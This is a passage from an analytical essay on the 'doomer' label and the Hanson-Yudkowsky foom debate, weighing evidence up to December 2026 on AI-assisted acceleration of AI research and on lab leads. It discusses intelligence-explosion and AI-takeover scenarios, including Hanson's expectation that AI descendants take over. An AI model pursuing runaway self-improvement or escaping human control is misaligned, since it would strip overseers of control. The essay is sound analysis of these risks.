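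Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) gives a narrow version of the conclusion, that the fear of one model dominating all the others now looks far-fetched. Sacks went further and dismissed "apocalyptic" predictions of job loss, because models still needed people to prompt them and check their work. He also described a dystopia in which corporations and the state use AI together for censorship and control, but thought competition between companies made it less likely.

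Three months later he blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for Americans' distrust of AI. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reported that he drew on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had traced more than $1 billion in spending on existential risk from AI to a small circle of donors. He also cited polling in which 83% of respondents in China and 39% in the United States thought that AI's benefits outweighed its harms. Open Philanthropy, the largest of the donors, replied that it supports technological progress as well as work on the risks. The blogger Matthew Adelstein pointed out that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, not the extinction risks that concern the billionaires. If so, the money does little to explain public distrust. The polling doesn't settle the matter either, because China and the United States differ in many ways besides American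 philanthropic spending.

The definition of "doomer" kept widening. In January 2026 Fortune (2026) described the "AI doomer mindset" as the view that unconstrained AI will eventually be "a net negative for humanity". Someone could hold that view because of unemployment and surveillance alone. On 2 December Higgins (2026), in *Hyster-AI*, defined doomers as "people who are worried about AI capabilities past the point of rational fear". This definition assumes what he needs to prove. If a fear turns out to be reasonable, the people who had it were never doomers, so no doomer can be right. Higgins himself wrote that recursive self-improvement is concerning "on the face of it", and a reader has to know how much concern is rational before applying his label to anyone.

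### Two separate questions

Classifying these people by whether they expect foom and whether they are alarmed works better than using the label "doomer". The table also has a column for explosive growth of any kind, because many people now use "foom" to mean that.

| | Expects foom in the original sense | Expects explosive growth of some kind | Alarmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Yes | Yes | Yes |
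| Christiano | Doubts it | Yes | Yes |
| Andreessen | Does not predict it | Yes | No |
| Hanson | Doubts it | Yes, eventually | Mostly not |

All four have the same answer in the middle column, so the loose sense of "foom" doesn't distinguish between them. The original sense separates Yudkowsky from Christiano, though critics would call both doomers. Accelerationists who welcome an explosion mostly seem to picture many companies and people sharing in it, which isn't foom in the original sense. Someone could welcome that kind of foom, perhaps because they trust the project that wins, but Andreessen's enthusiasm for competitive markets suggests he doesn't.

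Hanson and Andreessen have nearly identical rows in the table, but they disagree fundamentally about whether humans will stay in control. Andreessen wrote that humans "will always be the masters of technology", while Hanson expects artificial descendants to take over and minds this less than most people do.

Readers disagree about Hanson's "p(doom)", his estimate of the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. One reader of the foom debate put it below 1%, but may have confused it with Hanson's old estimate for foom, which was also below 1%. Another, recalling Hanson's posts on Twitter, said he gave human extinction about a 30% chance within a year of human-level AI. A third noted that even Hanson's good outcome, where AIs replace humans and build an interesting civilisation among the stars, would count as doom for Yudkowsky. On that definition, Hanson's p(doom) could be far above 30%. The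 same forecast can therefore give a very low or very high p(doom), because the disagreement is partly over whether that future is bad.

### What the labels do to an argument

The most damaging effect of these labels is that evidence against foom starts to look like evidence against every worry about AI. Suppose two people each put the chance of catastrophe at 20%, and both think foom would certainly be catastrophic. One gives foom a 15% chance and attributes the other five percentage points to slower routes. The other gives foom 5% and the slower routes 15 points. If both then learn that foom is impossible, the first person's estimate should fall to about 6%, but the second's only to about 16%. Anyone who calls both of them doomers will probably expect both to stop worrying, and may think the second dishonest for continuing.

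Sacks's post invites this mistake. Close competition between companies is relevant to Yudkowsky's scenario, but Christiano's worry never needed one company to win.

Many people who are called doomers reject the word. They object that outsiders chose it, and that it turns an estimate, which a person should revise as evidence comes in, into an identity to defend. The word is also ambiguous. One critic thought it meant someone who puts the chance of catastrophe above about 80%, then asked people at a party and got several other definitions. A few people have adopted it, as a joke or because it is short, and people at some Berkeley organisations that work on AI risk use it without malice. Others have responded by labelling their opponents "AI risk deniers".

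The replacements have problems too. "AI pessimist" would include Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, who criticise the AI industry and predictions of extinction equally harshly. Yudkowsky's "AI notkilleveryoneism" is clear, as even Andreessen granted, but few people use it. Rob Bensinger of MIRI has suggested naming people by their preferred policy on whether and when to build artificial general intelligence, which at least separates their policy views from their estimates of the risk.

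One reasonable defence of "doomer" is that critics need a name for the people who think an AI catastrophe is very likely. These people often know one another, rely on similar arguments and want similar policies, and some of them spend large sums promoting those policies. One critic complained that after Yudkowsky gave up on the name "AI safety", the only names left were inaccurate or rude, and chose a rude one.

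That works for a writer who explicitly uses the word to mean Yudkowsky and those who broadly agree with him. But in Andreessen's essay the word also covers people worried about hate speech, and *Fortune*'s definition covers anyone who thinks AI will do more harm than good. Those people share no forecast, so no single piece of evidence could show that they were wrong.

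## Did deep learning prove either side right?

Deep learning, which trains large neural networks on large amounts of data, came to dominate AI in the years after the debate. Supporters of both men have claimed that it proved their side right. The most thorough check came in 2023, when a LessWrong user went through the roughly 700 pages of the collected debate, looking for predictions that had since been tested.

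The reviewer used only one document to avoid picking out anyone's best or worst guesses. For each prediction, the reviewer asked whether the next fifteen years would have been more surprising to someone who believed Yudkowsky or someone who believed Hanson. The review did not assess foom itself, because neither man had said it would happen by 2023.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | 2023 verdict |
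|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a hand-built database of facts, a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Will AI arrive before ems? | Probably | Slightly less likely than not | Yudkowsky |
| Can AIs easily share what they have learned? | No | Yes, once designs converge | Hanson |
| Do better algorithms spread from one AI to others? | Rarely | Yes | Hanson |
| Does powerful AI need vast computing power? | No | Largely | Hanson |
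| Does AI need the knowledge that humans have built up? | Mostly not | Yes | Undecided |
| Will AI come from a few deep insights? | Yes | No, from many small ones | Undecided |

The reviewer concluded that Hanson had done a little better, though a reader who gave Cyc a lot of weight could call it a draw.

Hanson's clearest mistake was about Cyc. Douglas Lenat had turned to it after Eurisko, having decided that AIs learned slowly because they knew so little. Hanson expected serious AI projects to import Cyc's knowledge if knowing a lot mattered as much as Lenat thought, but modern language models have not needed it. Yudkowsky suggested replacing all of Cyc's English words with arbitrary symbols and seeing what it could still do, which he expected to be very little.

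Yudkowsky's clearest mistake was about computing power. He guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or maybe even one from 1996, could run a mind about as capable as a human's. The deep learning boom instead began in 2012 with AlexNet, an image-recognition network whose makers used graphics chips to train a much larger network than they otherwise could have. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on computing and infrastructure at $433 million for all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone, far more than a project run from a basement could afford.

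### Disputes over the scoring

The verdict on shared knowledge drew the most objections. The reviewer had argued that people can merge two image models by averaging their numerical weights, so the models could hardly store knowledge in incompatible forms. Christiano sided with Yudkowsky on this question. He wrote that companies mostly retrained their systems without reusing anything, and that this was very surprising on Hanson's view. Others added that averaging works only for models that share a starting point and the early part of their training, which rules out most pairs of large language models.

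Christiano would also have decided the question of human knowledge in Hanson's favor, because the most useful systems relied so heavily on imitating people. His two changes roughly cancel out.

The reviewer leaned towards Hanson on how many insights AI progress requires, because Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had described GPT-4 as a hundred small improvements on GPT-3. A commenter replied that the main differences were more computing power and the engineering needed to use it. In this view, the first system to reach a new level is often full of messy workarounds that later versions drop, so counting its parts overstates how many ideas it needed.

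When AlphaGo Zero learned Go without human games, Yudkowsky wrote that it had discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and played better for it, although Hanson had expected the need for such knowledge to slow AI down. Hanson called this very weak evidence, because he had always allowed that narrow tools could improve quickly without much content. The reviewer thought StarCraft II and Dota 2 counted against Yudkowsky, because they were more realistic games and their AI players had needed human data to get started. This is true of DeepMind's StarCraft player, but OpenAI's Dota player learned by playing against itself, with some help from hand-designed rewards. Games therefore don't settle much. Language models are a better test of general ability, and they start from an enormous amount of human writing.

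Yudkowsky later said that GPT-3 was even further from Hanson's position than Yudkowsky's own position had been. By his account, Hanson thought AI would need separate training in many domains, while Yudkowsky had argued that humans design cars without having a "Car Design Cortex". He said GPT-3 was simpler than he had expected and generalised more widely. The reviewer couldn't find the passage about cars in the book. Yudkowsky did predict there that human-level AI would be broad, but a broad system need not have a simple design.

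One commenter recalled Hanson's model as implying that deep learning could hardly work at all, because each skill would need its own engineering. In a separate discussion among effective altruists, one person was amazed that anyone could think a decade of deep learning had strongly vindicated Hanson. Someone else answered that Hanson had been wrong about Cyc and too keen on separate modules, but that his emphasis on computing power and data was closer to the truth than the picture of a small team with a few deep insights and an ordinary computer.

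Both criticisms seem right. Deep learning produced general systems from a fairly simple design, which Hanson didn't expect, and it used huge amounts of data and hardware, which Yudkowsky didn't expect. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes that the many techniques in modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from a much simpler process, training a program to predict a very large body of data. Both sides can cite this account, because the process is simple, as Yudkowsky's side would stress, but depends on the large amount of data that Hanson's side would emphasize.

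### The table in 2026

| Question | 2023 verdict | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyc | Yudkowsky | Yudkowsky |
| AI before ems | Yudkowsky | Yudkowsky, more clearly |
| Shared knowledge | Hanson | Hanson, more clearly |
| Shared algorithms | Hanson | Hanson, though secrecy slows the spread |
| Computing power | Hanson | Split |
| Human knowledge | Undecided | Undecided |
| Few or many insights | Undecided | Slightly Yudkowsky |

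Distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher), has strengthened Hanson's case on shared knowledge. The student learns from what the teacher writes, and both can use English, so distillation avoids the private concepts that Yudkowsky expected to keep AIs from sharing knowledge. The student's developer doesn't need the teacher's code or its owner's permission. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies in September 2026 of doing this on an "industrial" scale. It is unclear how much distillation helps. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) cites an American official who says Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, and two people familiar with the Chinese developers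 who called it one factor among several.

Algorithms still transfer well between companies, and companies act as if they do. When Anthropic let outside evaluators study its research in 2026, it kept much of what they saw confidential because the information "could accelerate other AI developers". If Yudkowsky had been right that improvements would not fit anyone else's system, Anthropic would have had little reason for this secrecy. But an improvement that would help every developer still gives a local advantage to the one that has it, for as long as it stays secret.

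Computing power is now the hardest row to score. MIT CSAIL, the university's computer science laboratory, described an earlier study which found that growth in computing power had contributed more to language models than better algorithms had, and increasingly so. On 4 December 2026, by contrast, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated recent gains in capability, and that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. On LessWrong, backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform* that the operation count includes the later stages of training. A reply pointed out that "most" leaves room for the largest models to have used more.

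Yudkowsky had expected returns on algorithms to dominate during an intelligence explosion, so this is a point in his favour. But it doesn't support the scenario of an AI taking off from a basement. Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers use it to find the algorithms, so a cheap final training run can depend on many expensive experiments.

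The value of better algorithms may also depend on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) accounts for a roughly 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Most of it came from replacing the LSTM, an older kind of network, with the Transformer, which underlies today's language models. The Transformer's advantage grows with the amount of computing power, and progress for small models was far slower than people had assumed. One of the 2023 commenters had asked whether modern chips or modern papers would have helped researchers more in 2008, and chose the papers. These results suggest that the papers would have helped much less without the chips.

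The same finding favours Yudkowsky's view of insights, since a single change of architecture, the Transformer, accounts for most of the gain. In Hanson's terms, it was a large lump. But Google researchers published it in 2017, so everyone could use it, and Google didn't pull far ahead of other companies.

### Is progress speeding up?

None of these rows tests foom directly. Evidence on its speed became available only in late 2026, well after Sacks declared that rapid take-off hadn't happened.

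The most important source is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems. METR estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic had improved its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as over the previous year and a half. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks studying internal performance data, computing budgets and staff surveys, and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration.

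The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed. Including models from other companies lowers it to 1.4. METR based its conclusions mainly on evidence that Anthropic redacted, and wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

If the doubling is real, AI must be helping individual researchers far more than twofold. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra is at METR but did not work on the assessment.

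1. A model's capability depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. If only the algorithms speed up, they have to speed up by more than the total does. Suppose each used to supply half of the growth. Doubling the total then means tripling the contribution from algorithms. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and experiments stay the same, progress rises with the square root of the work done. Researchers' output must therefore grow by the square of two to three, or four to nine times.
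3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which pushes the figure to around ten.

Anthropic's staff informally put it at about twelve. Cotra compares this to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside. A simple extrapolation of the trend gives superintelligence within a year.

The assumption about experiments is the weak step. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that a company whose researchers had become much more productive would buy them more computing power to match. He uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Multiplying labour alone by ten would multiply progress by about 3.5, while multiplying both by ten would multiply it by ten. Counting the extra compute cuts AI's share of the acceleration to below half.

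Another possible explanation for the doubling in Anthropic's pace of progress is that it adopted reasoning models late. These models learn by trial and error to work through problems at length before answering. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, points out that OpenAI's pace also roughly doubled once, in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. No one credited coding agents then, because they weren't good enough. Anthropic's doubling came about a year later and looks much the same. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also dates the general acceleration to the arrival of reasoning models, though one of its four measures showed no acceleration.

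OpenAI's data raise a similar problem. Pachocki published OpenAI's pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before any later training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the figures for 13 models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity went from falling about 2% a year to falling about 14%.

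This is a dramatic change, but it looks bigger because it followed several slow years. According to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and nearly all of OpenAI's progress came from later stages of training. *gw's Shortform* (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem, and then applied two years of ordinary research at once. Broader capability indices show no matching break. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026) reports METR's tentative explanation for this mismatch, which is that models differ in how much they gain from writing a longer answer.

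Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up in its own progress by October, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026). About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. In late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, nevertheless called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026). Both statements could be true if AI helped only enough to keep the pace steady as progress got harder.

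AI is probably speeding up AI research now, at least at Anthropic, but doubling the pace would still fall far short of foom. Fitting thirty years of progress at the old pace into even the two-year foom that Yudkowsky allowed would require an average speed-up of fifteen times.

### How strong is the loop?

Whether a doubling could grow into something like that depends on how much each improvement in AI helps produce the next. Naam calculated in September 2026 that the self-improvement loop would need to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away.

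If the loop is five times too weak, each improvement leads to another one-fifth its size, and the total improvement is 1.25 times the original. If it is ten times too weak, the total is about 1.11 times the original. On these numbers, AI usefully speeds up its own development, but the effect soon fades.

METR's later data suggest a stronger loop. If Anthropic's pace of progress has risen from 1 to 2, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then AI is responsible for 0.8 out of 2, or 40% of current progress. The loop would need to be only two and a half times as strong to sustain itself. With METR's lower estimate of 1.4, AI's share is about 23%, and the loop would still need to be more than four times as strong. Tadepalli's correction gives a similar answer. This conversion is crude because it treats the loop as having settled into a steady pace, but it shows how much the result depends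 on the redacted evidence. In all three versions, the loop is too weak to sustain itself today.

Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, asked what would happen once AI could do all of the research. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) use a quantity *r*, the number of times software doubles in quality for each doubling of the total research effort put into it. When AIs do the research, better software also means more research effort. Each doubling in quality then takes less time than the last if *r* is above 1 (about a fifth less at 1.5) and more if *r* is below 1 (twice as long at 0.5).

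They estimated *r* by comparing how fast AI software had improved with how fast the number of researchers had grown. Software seemed to be improving faster, so *r* was probably above 1. If so, AI running on the same chips could become dramatically better within months of full automation.

Computing power grew every year along with the number of researchers, so some of the progress this method attributes to researchers may be due to computing power. Eth and Davidson discuss this problem, along with the months it takes to train each new model, and think that more efficient experiments and shorter training runs could overcome both. The findings about the Transformer make the first problem worse, because an algorithm that helps only at larger scales will look like progress that could have happened on fixed hardware. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence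 explosion?*, accepts the point but thinks the effect is small. He guesses that companies measure their algorithms every few months, which is too short a time for growth in computing power to distort the result much.

Naam and Forethought therefore disagree mostly about whether research can keep accelerating without a growing supply of hardware. Current data can't resolve this, because nobody has yet observed a company automating its research while its number of chips stays the same. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop Anthropic's acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing fourfold a year.

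In November, Naam (2026) added evidence from inside OpenAI and Google. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares benchmark-based estimates of the length of task that AI can finish 80% of the time with figures from the companies' real work. The benchmarks implied tasks that would take a person 26.7 hours. OpenAI's internal figure was about twelve minutes, or 133 times shorter, and Google's was about nine minutes. Real research is evidently much messier than a benchmark. Naam anticipates the objection that Anthropic, which has published less, may be far ahead of both. If it is, its lead matters more than the self-improvement loop.

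### Is anyone pulling away?

Foom requires one project to leave the others behind, and so far the released models show no such lead. On 28 October 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, then open only to selected users, first on its index (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). By 17 November it ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). A day later it ranked another Google model third. The three companies were close together at the top, and first place had changed within weeks.

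The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and some months behind those of the leading companies. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro first in this group in December. Yudkowsky's scenario does not allow for a rival that close to the leader, let alone one that gives its model away.

The history of reasoning models also roughly fits Hanson's view of how innovations spread. If nostalgebraist is right, OpenAI found a way to double its pace and led for about a year, until Anthropic learned to do the same. However, a year would be a very long time if progress were fifteen times faster.

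A lead could still grow without the public seeing it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic's public models alone could be read as showing one jump followed by progress at the old rate. The acceleration becomes clear only when the internal models are included. If Anthropic kept progressing at twice the old rate while everyone else stayed at that rate, its lead would grow every year by a year's progress at the old rate, but the public rankings would show this only as fast as Anthropic released its models. Distillation wouldn't help its rivals much, because they can't train on the outputs of a model they can't use.
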